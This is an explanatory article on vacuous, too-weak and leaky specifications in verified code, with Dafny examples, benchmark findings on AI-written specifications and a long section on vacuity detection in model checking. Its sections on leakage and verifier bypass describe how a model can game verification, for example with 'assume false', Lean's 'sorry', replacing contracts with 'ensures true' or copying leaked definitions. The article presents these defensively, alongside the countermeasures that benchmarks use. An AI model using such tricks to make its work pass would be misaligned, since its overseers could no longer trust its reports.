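# Vacuous and trivially satisfiable specifications in AI-generated verified code

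## What does a proof that code meets its specification establish?

Formal verification is the practice of proving that a program meets a specification, using a tool called a verifier to check the proof. The specification is a formal statement of what the program must do, usually written as one condition on its inputs and another on its outputs. Verified code carries a stronger assurance than tested code because testing tries only some inputs, while a proof covers every input the specification permits. But the proof establishes only that the code meets the specification. If a program that does nothing useful could also meet it, even a valid proof provides very little assurance.

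A specification is trivially satisfiable when a trivial program, such as one that always returns the same constant, satisfies it. A related problem is the vacuous pass, where a property holds only because part of it never applies. For example, every program satisfies "The answer is right for every input that is both below zero and above ten", because no such input exists. Both problems are older than language models, but they have become more pressing because models now write code together with its proof, and some researchers train models by rewarding whatever the verifier accepts.

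### Contracts and the Hoare triple

A precondition is what a program may assume about its inputs, and whoever calls the program has to make sure that it holds. A postcondition is what must hold of the output whenever the precondition held of the input. Programmers often call the pair a contract. Here is a small one in the style of Dafny, a programming language with a verifier built into its compiler:

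```
method Abs(x: int) returns (y: int)
  ensures y >= 0
{
  if x >= 0 { y := x; } else { y := -x; }
}
```

The `ensures` line is the postcondition. A precondition would go on a `requires` line. This method has none, so it must meet its postcondition for every integer, as if it had `requires true`.

Logicians write the claim as {Pre} P {Post} and call it a Hoare triple, after the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who proposed the logic behind it in 1969. It means if Pre holds before the program P runs, Post holds once P has finished. For the method above, the triple is {true} Abs {y ≥ 0}.

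To prove a triple, the verifier reduces it to plain logic. It assumes the precondition, follows each path through the body and checks whether the postcondition must hold at the end. `Abs` has two paths. On the first, x ≥ 0 and y = x, so the verifier must show that x ≥ 0 implies x ≥ 0. On the second, x < 0 and y = −x, so it must show that x < 0 implies −x ≥ 0. Both implications hold for all integers, so the method passes.

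If the whole body of the absolute-value method is replaced with the single statement `y := 0`, the method still passes. There is one path, and the verifier only has to show that 0 ≥ 0. Dafny's own tutorial uses this example, and the verifier has made no mistake in it. It checks the body against the postcondition and ignores the method's name, as it would ignore a comment explaining what an absolute value is. No verifier can check whether the contract captures what the author had in mind, because that intention is not part of its input. The tutorial describes the result as a proof that the code matches its annotations, "assuming they are correct, of course!"

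### Dafny, Verus and Lean

Dafny, Verus and Lean recur in work on AI-written verified code. Dafny is an imperative language whose verifier runs every time the programmer compiles. The verifier translates the code and its contract into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, an SMT solver (a program that tries to determine automatically whether formulas about things such as numbers and arrays can be true). Verus does a similar job for Rust, a mainstream language for low-level systems code, and also relies on Z3. Programmers write their contracts and proofs in an extended Rust syntax, and Verus erases them before compilation, so they add no run-time overhead. Lean is both an interactive theorem prover and a functional programming language. The specification of a Lean function is typically a separate theorem about it. A person or a model proves the theorem step by step, and a small kernel then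 checks the proof.

These tools prove some properties that do not depend on the postcondition. Dafny also proves that the code has no run-time errors, such as division by zero or an array index out of bounds. Verus's guide has a function that multiplies an eight-bit number by eight. Verus rejects it even when it has no contract, because the result could overflow, and accepts it once a precondition limits the input to the range from −16 to 15. So a proof against an empty postcondition still establishes that the program will not fail in these ways on the inputs that the precondition permits, though the program may not do what it was meant to do.

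### A specification as a set of permitted behaviours

It helps to picture all conceivable pairs (x, y) of an input and an output, whether or not any program ever produces them. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, which presents a method for training models to write specifications, treat a specification as a set of such pairs. It admits (x, y) when

Pre(x) ⇒ Post(x, y)

and rejects the pair otherwise. A program that always gives the same output for the same input is a set of pairs too, namely those that it really produces. Verification establishes that the second set lies inside the first. It establishes nothing about how much else the first set contains.

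On a graph of output y against input x, the postcondition y ≥ 0 for `Abs` allows every point in the upper half of the plane, including the horizontal axis. The absolute value function, a V with its point at the origin, lies in this region. So do the horizontal axis, which is the graph of a program that always returns 0, and the parabola y = x². Any program whose graph stays in this region satisfies the postcondition, even if it departs from the V that the author wanted.

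Further clauses narrow the set of allowed outputs. Adding `ensures x >= 0 ==> y == x`, where the arrow means "implies", reduces the allowed outputs for non-negative inputs from a quadrant to a diagonal line. It adds no restriction for negative inputs, because an implication is true whenever its first half is false. A program that returns x for non-negative inputs and 7 for all others still passes. Adding `ensures x < 0 ==> y == -x` leaves only the V-shaped graph of the absolute value function.

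Adding a precondition can enlarge the set of admitted pairs, though it is easy to assume the opposite. If the author adds `requires x >= 0` to the strict version, the precondition is false for negative x, so the implication is true whatever y is. The left half of the plane becomes admissible, including the part below the axis. In general, the admitted set consists of all pairs where the precondition fails or the postcondition holds. The set therefore fills the plane if the postcondition is `true`, because every pair satisfies it, or if the precondition is `false`, because every input fails it.

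An exercise in the Dafny tutorial leads to this case. It keeps all three strict postconditions on `Abs`, changes the body to `y := x + 2`, and leaves the reader to find a precondition under which the method verifies. The answer is x = −1, the only integer for which x + 2 is the absolute value of x. With the body `y := x + 1` there is no such integer, so the only precondition that works is `false`. The method then verifies with a complete and correct postcondition, although its body computes the wrong answer for every integer.

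Huang and colleagues measure how many input-output pairs a specification admits beyond those the existing program produces, and they explicitly distinguish this from inferring what the program's author intended. For example, a contract for a search function might permit it to return any position at which an item occurs. A program that always returns the first such position produces fewer pairs than the contract admits, but nothing is wrong with the contract. What the program does, what the specification admits and what the author wanted are three separate sets, and the verifier compares only the first two. The third exists as a formal object only to the extent that someone has written it down.

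### Programs that never finish

The Hoare triple does not require P to terminate. Manna and Pnueli (1975), in *Axiomatic Approach to Total Correctness of Programs*, distinguish partial from total correctness. Hoare's method proves partial correctness, which means that the program gives a correct result whenever it terminates. Total correctness also requires the program to terminate.

Under the partial reading, a program that loops forever meets every postcondition because it never returns an output that could be wrong. In the picture above, it produces no pairs, and the empty set is a subset of every set. The total reading rules this out by requiring termination. Dafny proves termination by default, except in loops that the programmer has specially marked, and Huang and colleagues include termination in their definition of the triple. The meaning of "verified" therefore depends partly on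 which reading the tool uses.

### "Too weak" and "too strong"

Some papers in this field call a specification "sound" where others would call it "complete", and vice versa. In *VERINA*, a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean, Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) call a specification sound when only correct programs satisfy it. In *VeriContest*, a benchmark of 1,006 competitive-programming problems in Verus, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) call it sound when every correct program satisfies it, and complete when no incorrect program does. Huang and colleagues use the words as Xie and colleagues do.

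A specification is too weak if it admits behaviour that its author meant to exclude, and too strong if it rejects programs that its author would have accepted. A precondition that excludes more inputs makes the whole specification weaker. One VERINA task, for example, is to remove the element at position k from an array, counting from zero, and the right precondition is that k is less than the array's length. If a model writes "k is less than the length minus one", the specification is too weak, because a program may do anything when asked to remove the last element. If it writes "k is less than the length plus one", the specification is too strong, because a program must handle a position that does not exist.

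A specification that is too strong is also easier to notice than one that is too weak, because it makes the proof of a correct program fail and somebody investigates. If the specification is too weak, the proof succeeds and nothing prompts anyone to check it.

### Who supplies the specification, the code and the proof

To produce AI-written verified code, someone supplies a specification, a language model writes the code and a proof that the code meets it, and a verifier checks the proof. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) calls this "vericoding", as opposed to "vibe coding" from a description in ordinary language. The benchmark contains 12,504 formal specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. The model receives a file containing the specification and fills in the missing code and proof. A script searches the model's text for known ways of getting past the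 verifier without a proof, such as Lean's placeholder `sorry`, and then the verifier runs. If either step fails, the model gets the error messages and tries again, with up to five attempts on most tasks. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean.

Nothing in that loop tests the specification. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of the specifications they had machine-translated between the three languages and found a handful that admitted trivial solutions. Some had lost content in translation. In others, the original human-written specification had not fully captured its author's description. On such a task, a program that returns a constant can count as a success.

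A model may write the specification as well as the code and proof. Xie and colleagues scored ten models on each of these tasks. The strongest, GPT-5.5, wrote correct code from a description in 97.51% of cases, an adequate specification in 57.16% and a valid proof in 13.82%. It got all three right in 6.76%. Proof was the hardest part, but the verifier rejects a failed proof. The specification errors are more worrying here, because the verifier does not reject a specification for being too weak. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on programming with language models, argues that formal verification shifts the burden of precision onto the specification without removing it.

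In larger verified programs, a contract that is too weak tends to be exposed as soon as the proof of another function relies on it. Dafny and Verus verify each function separately, and the proof of a caller may use only the contract of the function it calls, not the body. The first version of `Abs`, for example, has the correct body but the weak postcondition y ≥ 0. A caller that computes `Abs(3)` cannot prove that the result is 3, so Dafny rejects that assertion even though the code returns 3. Similarly, no caller can establish the precondition `false` at a point that the program can reach. But most of the tasks in Bursuc and colleagues' benchmark require only one function, so no other verified code depends on its contract.

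## In what ways can useless code satisfy a specification?

A degenerate implementation is a program that satisfies its specification without doing the intended task. A program f satisfies a contract when

∀x. Pre(x) ⇒ Post(x, f(x))

so a degenerate f can pass for two reasons. Either Pre(x) excludes the inputs on which f would go wrong, or Post(x, y) accepts the useless outputs that f gives. The extreme cases, `requires false` and `ensures true`, are easy to spot. A subtler mistake can sit in a single clause of a contract whose other clauses are fine.

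### Preconditions that exclude too much

A precondition is unsatisfiable when no input meets it:

∀x. ¬Pre(x)

A slip in negation is enough to cause this. Suppose some existing code rejects bad percentages with the test `percent < 0 || percent > 100`, and a programmer wants the opposite of that test as a precondition. Someone who changes the "or" to "and" but forgets to reverse the two comparisons gets this:

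```
method Discount(price: int, percent: int) returns (p: int)
  requires percent < 0 && percent > 100
  ensures p == price - price * percent / 100
{
  p := 0;
}
```

No number is both below 0 and above 100, so the precondition is a contradiction. The verifier assumes the precondition, and every statement follows from a contradiction, including that 0 is the correct price. The postcondition is exactly what the programmer wanted, but it doesn't affect whether the code verifies. As with `requires false`, a verified program can call `Discount` only from unreachable code.

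In an antecedent failure, a requirement of the form "if A then B" holds only because A is never true. Post, Hoenicke and Podelski (2011), in *Vacuous Real-time Requirements*, trace the term to Beatty and Bryant, who used it for formulas that hold trivially in a given model of a system. Post and colleagues show that one requirement can also cause this failure in another before anyone has built a system. In their example, one requirement governs what must happen once a button has stayed pressed for more than 5 seconds, and another forbids it from staying pressed for more than 3. A system can satisfy both, but the first requirement never applies. They checked more than 200 requirements from ten components of Bosch automotive projects. Eight components had no such conflicts, one had a conflict, and one was too hard for their tool to check.

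The same conflict can occur inside a contract, as when `requires x >= 0` leaves the absolute value's clause about negative inputs without effect.

Even a satisfiable precondition can exclude too many inputs. Suppose Pre′ is stricter than Pre, so that Pre′(x) implies Pre(x) for every x. The inputs meeting Pre′ are a subset of those meeting Pre, so every program that satisfies the contract with Pre also satisfies it with Pre′, and other programs may too. A stronger precondition therefore makes a weaker specification. This feels backwards because a precondition, unlike a postcondition, is an obligation on the caller rather than the program.

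If the programmer corrects the precondition of `Discount` to `0 <= percent <= 100`, the body `p := 0` no longer verifies. But if the precondition is `percent == 0`, the body `p := price` verifies even though it never applies a discount.

### Postconditions that accept anything, or accept one fixed answer

A postcondition is tautological when it accepts every output for every permitted input:

∀x, y. Pre(x) ⇒ Post(x, y)

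Some clauses look as though they have content but, like `ensures true`, exclude nothing. The clause `ensures r != 0 || r != 1` is always true because no number equals both 0 and 1 (the author meant "and"). The clause `ensures n >= 0` is also always true if `n` has Dafny's type `nat`, which contains no negative numbers.

Such slips occur in specifications that experts have written and reviewed. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 Lean programming tasks with human-written reference specifications. The audit found arguable errors in 80 of the references, and the benchmark's authors accepted every finding. In 48 of the 80, the error came from a recurring mistake in expressing the condition in Lean, such as the wrong operator precedence. The paper's list of error types includes "vacuous disjunct".

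Lean permits another variant, because the theorem that serves as a function's specification does not have to mention the function. A proof that n + 0 = n is valid whatever the function does. *P³* (2026), which presents a method for planning a program and its proof together, accordingly classifies a specification as vacuous if its properties are either trivial or irrelevant to the code's behaviour.

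A specification has a constant solution when a single output c is acceptable for every permitted input:

∃c. ∀x. Pre(x) ⇒ Post(x, c)

The standard example is the postcondition y ≥ 0 for absolute value, which a program can satisfy by always returning c = 0. The postcondition is too weak but not vacuous, since it applies to every input and rejects every negative output. Some program can satisfy a contract if ∀x. Pre(x) ⇒ ∃y. Post(x, y), where the acceptable output y may differ from input to input. A constant solution requires the opposite quantifier order, because a single output c must work for every input the precondition allows.

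A constant solution is a reason to suspect the contract, but does not prove it defective, since a function that returns a version number should be constant. The same is true of other programs that ignore the task, such as one that returns its input unchanged, which passes whenever Post(x, x) holds for all permitted x.

### A missing clause: the sorting example

Most weak specifications reject some wrong programs and admit others. If Intended(x, y) stands for what the author wanted, the defect is

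∃x, y. Pre(x) ∧ Post(x, y) ∧ ¬Intended(x, y)

Unlike the earlier formulas, this one refers to something outside the contract, so nobody can test it from the contract alone.

Sorting a list shows how the clauses work together. The obvious requirement is that the result is in increasing order:

```
method Sort(s: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
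{
  r := [];
}
```

In Dafny, `|r|` is the length of r. The method verifies because an empty list has no two elements that could be out of order.

An author who notices this might add `ensures |r| == |s|`, which requires the result to be as long as the input. The empty list then fails for any non-empty input, but a list of zeros of the same length, `r := seq(|s|, i => 0)`, still passes because the contract does not relate the values in the result to those in the input.

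The next idea might be to require that a value occurs in the result exactly when it occurs in the input. The list of zeros now fails, but repeated values still cause trouble. For the input [2, 1, 2], the output [1, 1, 2] is in order, has the right length and contains the right values, yet it has lost a 2 and gained a 1. As *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) notes, comparing which elements occur is adequate for lists without repetitions. In general, the contract has to count them:

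```
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
  ensures multiset(r) == multiset(s)
```

A multiset is a set that records how often each element occurs. The second clause makes the length clause redundant, because two lists with the same elements in the same numbers have the same length. If the second clause were the whole specification, a program could satisfy it by returning its input unsorted.

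If the contract requires the output to be both sorted and a rearrangement of the input, each input has only one possible output. *Equivalence Checking of Non-deterministic Operations* (2019) proves this by induction on the length of the list. The empty list has only one rearrangement. Any two sorted rearrangements of a longer list both start with its smallest element. Removing that element from each leaves two sorted rearrangements of the same shorter list, which are equal by the induction hypothesis. So every program that meets the contract sorts its input, although the contract doesn't restrict the algorithm or its speed.

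The argument depends on whether the ordering allows ties. If a program sorts customer records by surname, two customers called Smith may come out in either order, and the specification's author has to decide whether that matters.

The empty list can also satisfy a clause about membership. Suppose a function should return a sorted list without duplicates, and its author tries to cover both membership and duplicates by writing "x is in the result exactly when x is in the input and occurs once in the result". An empty result satisfies this clause for any input, because both sides of "exactly when" are then false for every x.

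Models seem to write partially weak specifications far more often than trivial ones. *Re:Form* (2025), a preliminary study of training models on Dafny by reinforcement learning, sorted 115 failures by cause. The specification was too weak in 60 of them and trivial in 4. The other 51 had specifications that Dafny could not verify. The sample is small and comes from one training project.

### What the program must leave unchanged

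A program that modifies data in place can do what its contract asks and damage everything else. The following method should add an amount to one account in an array of balances:

```
method Deposit(a: array<int>, k: int, amount: int)
  requires 0 <= k < a.Length
  modifies a
  ensures a[k] == old(a[k]) + amount
{
  var v := a[k] + amount;
  forall i | 0 <= i < a.Length { a[i] := v; }
}
```

Here `old(a[k])` is the value of `a[k]` when the method started, and `modifies a` allows the method to write to any element of the array. The body gives account k the right balance and then gives every other account the same balance. It verifies, because the postcondition mentions only account k. The missing clause is

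∀i ≠ k. a′[i] = a[i]

where a′ is the array afterwards. Verification researchers call this a frame condition. Authors tend to forget it because a human reader takes for granted that a deposit into one account leaves the others alone.

The in-place sorting contract in the survey *Loop invariants* (2012) similarly uses `old` to require that the final array be a permutation of the original. Without `old`, the contract could not relate the final array to the original, and a program could satisfy it by overwriting the array with zeros.

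Functions that return a new value need such clauses too. In Ye and colleagues' benchmark, the task of removing the element at position k has three postconditions: the result is one element shorter, the elements before k are unchanged, and the later elements have moved one place to the left. Without the second postcondition, a program given [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and k = 2 could return [2, 2, 4, 5]. The benchmark includes this wrong output as a test of that clause.

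### Empty ranges, default values and "no answer"

The empty list passed the first sorting contract because a "for all" statement is true when there is nothing for it to range over. Many search functions allow a similar escape, because they need a way to report failure:

```
method Search(a: seq<int>, k: int) returns (pos: int)
  ensures pos != -1 ==> 0 <= pos < |a| && a[pos] == k
{
  pos := -1;
}
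```

The contract guarantees that any position returned is correct, but `Search` never returns one. In general, the postcondition has the form

y = none ∨ Good(x, y)

which makes "none" a constant solution. The same thing happens with functions that return an optional value or an error code. The repair is to allow "none" only when no good answer exists. For `Search`, that means adding a clause that if `pos` is −1, no element of the list equals k.

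A contract with this repair can still be too weak. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well models translate programming problems into Verus specifications, gives the example of a search for the first position of a value in a sorted array. One of its faulty specifications handles −1 correctly but doesn't require the position to be the first. For the value 20 in [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], it accepts position 3, although the right answer is 1.

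An "exists" clause can also be trivially true. Suppose an author wants to require that r is an element of a and writes `exists i :: 0 <= i < |a| ==> r == a[i]`. The arrow should be "and". As written, i = −1 satisfies the clause for any r, because it makes the left side of the implication false.

Default values can make a wrong output match a specification by accident. Lean requires even a meaningless expression to have a value, and `s[i]!` gives a default, 0 for integers, when i is out of range. In the element-removal contract, the clause about unchanged elements therefore relies on the clause about length. Without the length clause, the empty array would be an acceptable result of removing position 2 from [0, 0, 0], because reading position 0 or 1 of the empty array gives 0, which matches the input.

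Useless code can also satisfy a specification whose own definitions contain placeholders. If a postcondition requires the output to equal the value of a helper function, and the helper is a stub that always returns 0, then only a program that returns 0 is correct. Bursuc and colleagues list specifications that return a default value instead of an implementation among the typical faults in their Verus files. They also found placeholder values in 36 of the 677 Dafny tasks that came from APPS, a collection of programming problems.

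### Postconditions that no output meets

A contract can also ask for the impossible. It is enough for one permitted input to have no acceptable output:

∃x. Pre(x) ∧ ∀y. ¬Post(x, y)

A method that should halve an integer has this problem if the author forgets to require an even input. No terminating program can satisfy `2 * h == n` for n = 1. An endless loop can, if the verifier proves only partial correctness:

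```
method Half(n: int) returns (h: int)
  ensures 2 * h == n
  decreases *
{
  while true decreases * { }
}
```

The annotation `decreases *` turns off Dafny's termination check. A `while true` loop with no `break` never exits, so the verifier treats the end of the method as unreachable and has no output to check.

A more dangerous case is a function with such a contract and no body at all. Programmers declare functions this way to stand for code that is still to come or that exists in another language. The verifier then takes the contract on trust:

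```
method Half(n: int) returns (h: int)
  ensures 2 * h == n

method Caller()
  ensures 0 == 1
{
  var h := Half(1);
}
```

After the call, the verifier assumes that twice some integer is 1. That is a contradiction, so it accepts the proof that 0 equals 1, and it would accept a proof of any other claim at that point.

Sosso and colleagues found that 15 of the flawed references used "P and Q" where "if P then Q" was right, a mistake that can make a contract impossible to satisfy. If P is "the list is non-empty" and Q describes the result for such lists, no output can satisfy the faulty version when the list is empty, because P is false.

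Specifications can also conflict even when each can be satisfied on its own. For example, one theorem might require a function to return 0 for the empty list while another requires 1. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for building verified software repositories, distinguishes this error from a single specification S that no implementation satisfies, which it expresses as ¬∃impl. S(impl).

Impossible specifications can also make a comparison between specifications vacuous. CLEVER accepts a model's specification Q if there is a proof that it is equivalent to the reference P:

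∀f. (∀x. P(f, x)) ↔ (∀x. Q(f, x))

If no program satisfies specification P or specification Q, then "f satisfies P" and "f satisfies Q" are both false for every program f, so P and Q are logically equivalent however different they are. Sosso and colleagues found two such cases among the equivalences that Claude Opus 4.6 proved.

### Who notices

The table shows what happens when the author of the body and the author of a verified caller each run the verifier.

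| Defect | Author of the body | Author of a verified caller |
|---|---|---|
| No input meets the precondition | Proof succeeds | Every reachable call fails to verify |
| Precondition excludes too much | Proof succeeds | Calls with the excluded inputs fail to verify |
| Postcondition is tautological, has a constant solution or lacks a clause | Proof succeeds | Proof fails only if it needs the missing fact |
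| No output meets the postcondition | Proof fails, if the verifier requires termination | Proof succeeds, even for false statements |

The caller is a less reliable safeguard than the table may suggest. A caller that runs a binary search on the result of `Sort` needs the list to be in order. The weakest sorting contract guarantees that, so the caller verifies even though `Sort` always returns an empty list. A caller that cannot prove a precondition can add it to its own contract, which passes the problem to its own callers. This may continue until the caller is unverified code, such as a web page or an ordinary test script, which doesn't have to prove preconditions. That code can call `Discount` with 20 percent, and it will return 0.

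Sosso and colleagues' results fit the pattern that an overly weak specification escapes notice more easily than one that is too strong. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a program and proved it correct against 13 of the 17 flawed entries whose error type suggested an overly weak specification, but against only 21 of the other 64. Sosso and colleagues call the comparison exploratory because they inferred the direction of each error from its type. Overall, attempts to prove a program correct exposed only about half of the flawed references.

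### Specification leakage

A specification leaks when it contains the solution in a form that the program can call or copy:

```
function SumTo(n: nat): nat {
  if n == 0 then 0 else n + SumTo(n - 1)
}

method Sum(n: nat) returns (s: nat)
  ensures s == SumTo(n)
{
  s := SumTo(n);
}
```

The logical form is Post(x, y) := (y = g(x)), where g is a function that a computer can run. This specification permits exactly one output for each input, and the program returns it, so the specification is neither vacuous nor weak. In ordinary verification, such a definition is often a good specification, because a slow, simple function is easy to check and is therefore a sound standard for a fast, complicated one.

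Leakage is mainly a problem for benchmarks and training. A model that copies the definition gets credit for writing and proving a program when it has done neither in any useful sense. The copied code passes verification and gives callers correct results, so only someone who reads the solution is likely to notice.

Benchmark designers have tried several ways to stop models from copying a specification as code. Ye and colleagues wrote their specifications so that a model could not use them directly as code, but *WybeCoder* (2026), a paper on generating verified imperative programs, presents one of their tasks as an example of leakage. CLEVER uses definitions that a computer cannot run, which *WybeCoder* describes as an incomplete fix. Bursuc and colleagues use ghost functions in Dafny and Verus. These exist only for the verifier, so the program cannot call them, but a model can still read the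 definition and write its own copy. *WybeCoder* keeps the leaking specifications but requires programs in an imperative style, with loops and assignments, so the model has to write code that differs from the definition and prove that the two agree.

### Verifier bypass

A bypass gets the verifier to accept code without a proof that the code meets its contract. In Dafny, one line is enough:

```
method Sort(s: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
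  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
  ensures multiset(r) == multiset(s)
{
  assume {:axiom} false;
}
```

The `assume` command makes the verifier take a statement as true. After `assume false`, the verifier can prove the whole sorting contract, even though the method sorts nothing. Lean's `sorry` has the same effect for a theorem. Bursuc and colleagues' Dafny files use `assume false` to mark where the model should put its code, so an untouched file would pass verification. This is one reason they also search each submission for forbidden commands.

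Like `requires false`, the false assumption in the body of `Sort` gives the verifier a contradiction to start from. But callers must prove a precondition, so `requires false` blocks every reachable call. Nobody has to prove the assumption, so callers of this `Sort` would rely on its contract as if it were true. The sorting contract is already complete, so improving it would not help.

A model can also cheat by editing the contract. If it replaces the postconditions with `ensures true`, the proof is valid, but it proves a different contract from the one in the task. Bursuc and colleagues prevent this by not letting the model change the specification. They also anticipated that a model could comment out the specification by opening a comment in one editable part of the file and closing it in another, but they did not see any model try this.

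A search for bypasses does not detect a degenerate implementation of a weak specification, because the specification is intact, the file contains no forbidden command, and the proof is valid.

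## How does model checking detect that a property holds vacuously?

Hardware engineers ran into vacuous passes in the 1990s, and researchers developed an automatic check for them. The check changes one part of the specification to make the whole harder to satisfy, then repeats the verification. If the harder version also holds, the original result did not depend on that part, and someone should find out why.

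Model checking is a form of verification for systems that run indefinitely, such as a processor or a shared communication line. An engineer describes the system as a finite set of states and the permitted steps between them. A run is an infinite sequence of states that follows those steps, and the model checker automatically determines whether every run has a given property.

Engineers write the properties in a temporal logic, which adds operators about time to the usual "and", "or", "not" and "implies". In linear temporal logic (LTL), G p means that p holds now and at every later moment. F p means that p holds now or at some later moment, and X p means that p holds at the next step. The standard example in work on vacuity is

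G(req → F grant)

`req` and `grant` are signals that are on or off in each state. The formula requires that whenever there is a request, a grant eventually follows.

If a system violates the property, the model checker returns a counterexample, here a run where some request never gets a grant. The engineer can study that run to find the fault. In 2003, Armoni, Fix and colleagues noted in *Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic* that when a property held, most model checkers offered nothing comparable and just reported success.

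### A system that never issues a request

Suppose an engineer checks this property on an arbiter, a circuit that decides which device may use a shared bus, and a mistake in the model leaves the request line permanently off. `req` is then false throughout every run, so the implication is always true and the property holds, even if the arbiter could never grant a request.

This is the antecedent failure that Beatty and Bryant described in 1994, in work on verifying a microprocessor. The formula itself is fine, unlike the contradictory precondition of `Discount`. Requests are possible in general, but this system never makes one, so nobody could find the problem by reading the specification alone.

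An engineer can guard against vacuity by writing a separate check that some run reaches a request. Armoni and colleagues described this as the prevailing industry practice at the time. One commercial tool, FormalCheck, searched for triggering conditions that never occur. But a handwritten check covers only the failures the engineer has thought of, and a formula can be vacuous in places other than its "if" part.

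### Witness formulas

In 1997, Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh proposed a definition of vacuity that covers every part of a formula. Suppose a system satisfies a formula φ, and ψ is a subformula of φ. Then ψ does not affect φ in that system if φ still holds when any other formula replaces ψ. The system satisfies φ vacuously if φ has at least one such subformula. In the arbiter without requests, `grant` does not affect the formula, because the formula would hold with anything in its place.

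The original method tested for vacuity with a witness formula, a second formula chosen so that the system satisfies φ non-vacuously exactly when it satisfies both. For the arbiter, "some run reaches a request" works as the witness. An engineer might write the same check by hand, but the aim was for a tool to generate it. The right witness formula is less obvious for more complicated kinds of vacuity, and Armoni and colleagues considered the original method quite limited. For example, it did not handle LTL.

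### Replacing a part by true or false

There are infinitely many possible replacements for ψ, so they cannot all be tried. Kupferman and Vardi (1999; journal version 2003) showed that when ψ occurs only once in the formula, one replacement is enough, and which one depends on the polarity of ψ. The polarity is positive if ψ lies under an even number of negations and negative if the number is odd. Since "if A then B" is equivalent to "not A, or B", the "if" part of an implication sits under one extra negation.

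Making a positive part true at more moments can only make the whole formula easier to satisfy. The hardest replacement is therefore false, which never holds. If φ survives that replacement, it survives all of them. For a negative part the effect is reversed, and the hardest replacement is true. The rule is

- positive polarity: replace ψ by false;
- negative polarity: replace ψ by true.

In G(req → F grant), `grant` is positive. Replacing it by false gives G(req → F false). "Eventually false" can never hold, so the implication reduces to "no request", and the whole formula becomes

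G ¬req

`req` is negative, because it is the "if" part. Replacing it by true gives G(true → F grant), which reduces to

G F grant

This requires that at every moment a grant eventually occurs, so grants must occur infinitely often. Both new formulas imply the original. The table shows the results for three arbiters that all satisfy G(req → F grant).

| Arbiter | G ¬req | G F grant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
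| No requests and no grants ever occur | Holds | Fails | Vacuous: `grant` does not matter |
| Devices may make requests or stay silent, and grants come only on request | Fails | Fails | Not vacuous |
| Devices may make requests, and a grant comes every ten steps regardless | Fails | Holds | Vacuous: `req` does not matter |

In this procedure the engineer hopes that the harder formulas fail. When G ¬req fails, the model checker returns a counterexample, which is a run that contains a request. Because the system satisfies the original property, that request is eventually granted. The run is therefore an "interesting" trace, one in which the property had something to constrain. The engineer can inspect it to judge whether the request and the grant happen as they should.

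### Parts that occur more than once

The replacement rule can miss vacuity when the same part of a formula occurs with both polarities. For example, G(p → p) is true in every system, whatever the value of p. A tool that treats the two occurrences of p separately replaces the left one with true, which gives G p, and the right one with false, which gives G ¬p. If p is sometimes on and sometimes off, both formulas fail, so the tool finds no vacuity.

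Replacing both occurrences of p by the same constant does not solve the problem. The formula G(p → X p) requires p to stay on once it is on, which is a real restriction, but it holds trivially with either true or false in both places. A tool that used constants would therefore report, for any system that satisfies the formula, that p does not matter.

Armoni and colleagues met this difficulty at Intel, whose property language, ForSpec, has operators such as "exclusive or" that give even a single occurrence mixed polarity. They replaced p by a new signal x that may be on or off at each moment of the run, in any pattern:

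∀x. φ[p ← x]

Here φ[p ← x] is φ with x in place of every p. If φ[p ← x] holds for every pattern of x, then p does not affect φ. G(x → x) holds for every pattern, so the check now reports G(p → p) as vacuous. G(x → X x) fails when x is on at the first step and off at the second, so p affects G(p → X p). This definition is called trace vacuity because x can vary along a run, or trace.

A tool might instead follow the original IBM definition literally and consider only formulas as replacements. But the result can then depend on irrelevant details of the model, as Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010) explain for a formula of this kind in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*. If a system's only signal is p, and p is always on, every moment of the run looks the same, so any formula about p has the same truth value throughout. No replacement can make G(p → X p) fail, so p appears not to matter.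 If the system also has an unrelated signal q that alternates between on and off, replacing p with q gives G(q → X q), which fails. So p now matters, although nothing about p has changed. With trace vacuity, p matters in both versions of the system.

Armoni and colleagues still recommend checking single occurrences as well. For example, if q is never true in a system, the second p in p ∧ G(q → p) doesn't affect whether the formula holds. The first p does, because it requires p to be true at the first moment, so a tool that replaced both occurrences together would miss the antecedent failure.

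Branching-time logics can distinguish between several possible futures of the same state. Gurfinkel and Chechik showed that for these logics, irrelevant changes to the model can alter the result even under trace vacuity. Their alternative definition agrees with trace vacuity for LTL, but checking it takes much more computation in the general case. For formulas that only make claims about all possible futures, they showed that ordinary model checking is enough to detect vacuous satisfaction.

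### What the check costs

To check trace vacuity, a tool adds x to the system as an extra signal that nothing controls, then runs the model checker on the changed formula. Each run takes time linear in the size of the system and exponential in the length of the formula, as is usual for LTL model checking. Formulas are usually short and systems are very large, so the linear part matters more. Checking a whole formula takes one run for each of its parts.

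Detecting vacuity in LTL is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. Ball and Kupferman's *Vacuity in Testing* summarises this as no harder than model checking, and leaves open whether it is easier. Detection is much harder under the alternative in which x must have the same value whenever the system returns to the same state. Armoni and colleagues proved that this version is co-NP-complete in the size of the system, which they considered completely impractical.

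Running a separate check for each part can still be slow. Armoni and colleagues reported results for seven properties from real processor designs, which required between 2 and 129 changed formulas each. Four of the properties had at least one part that did not matter, two had none, and the checks for the seventh timed out. For the six that finished, checking vacuity took between about 1.1 and 26 times as long as checking the property itself. The tool can skip some checks by starting with the largest parts, because if a part does not matter, nothing inside it matters either. Reports that name the larger parts are also easier to read.

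Intel found vacuity checks mostly useful when engineers had simplified the model, or added assumptions about its environment, to make model checking feasible. These changes sometimes removed behaviour that the property was about. In one example, a wrong assumption about the environment fixed a signal at "off", and the property passed because its condition could no longer occur. Such an assumption has the same effect as a precondition that excludes too much.

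### The 20% figure

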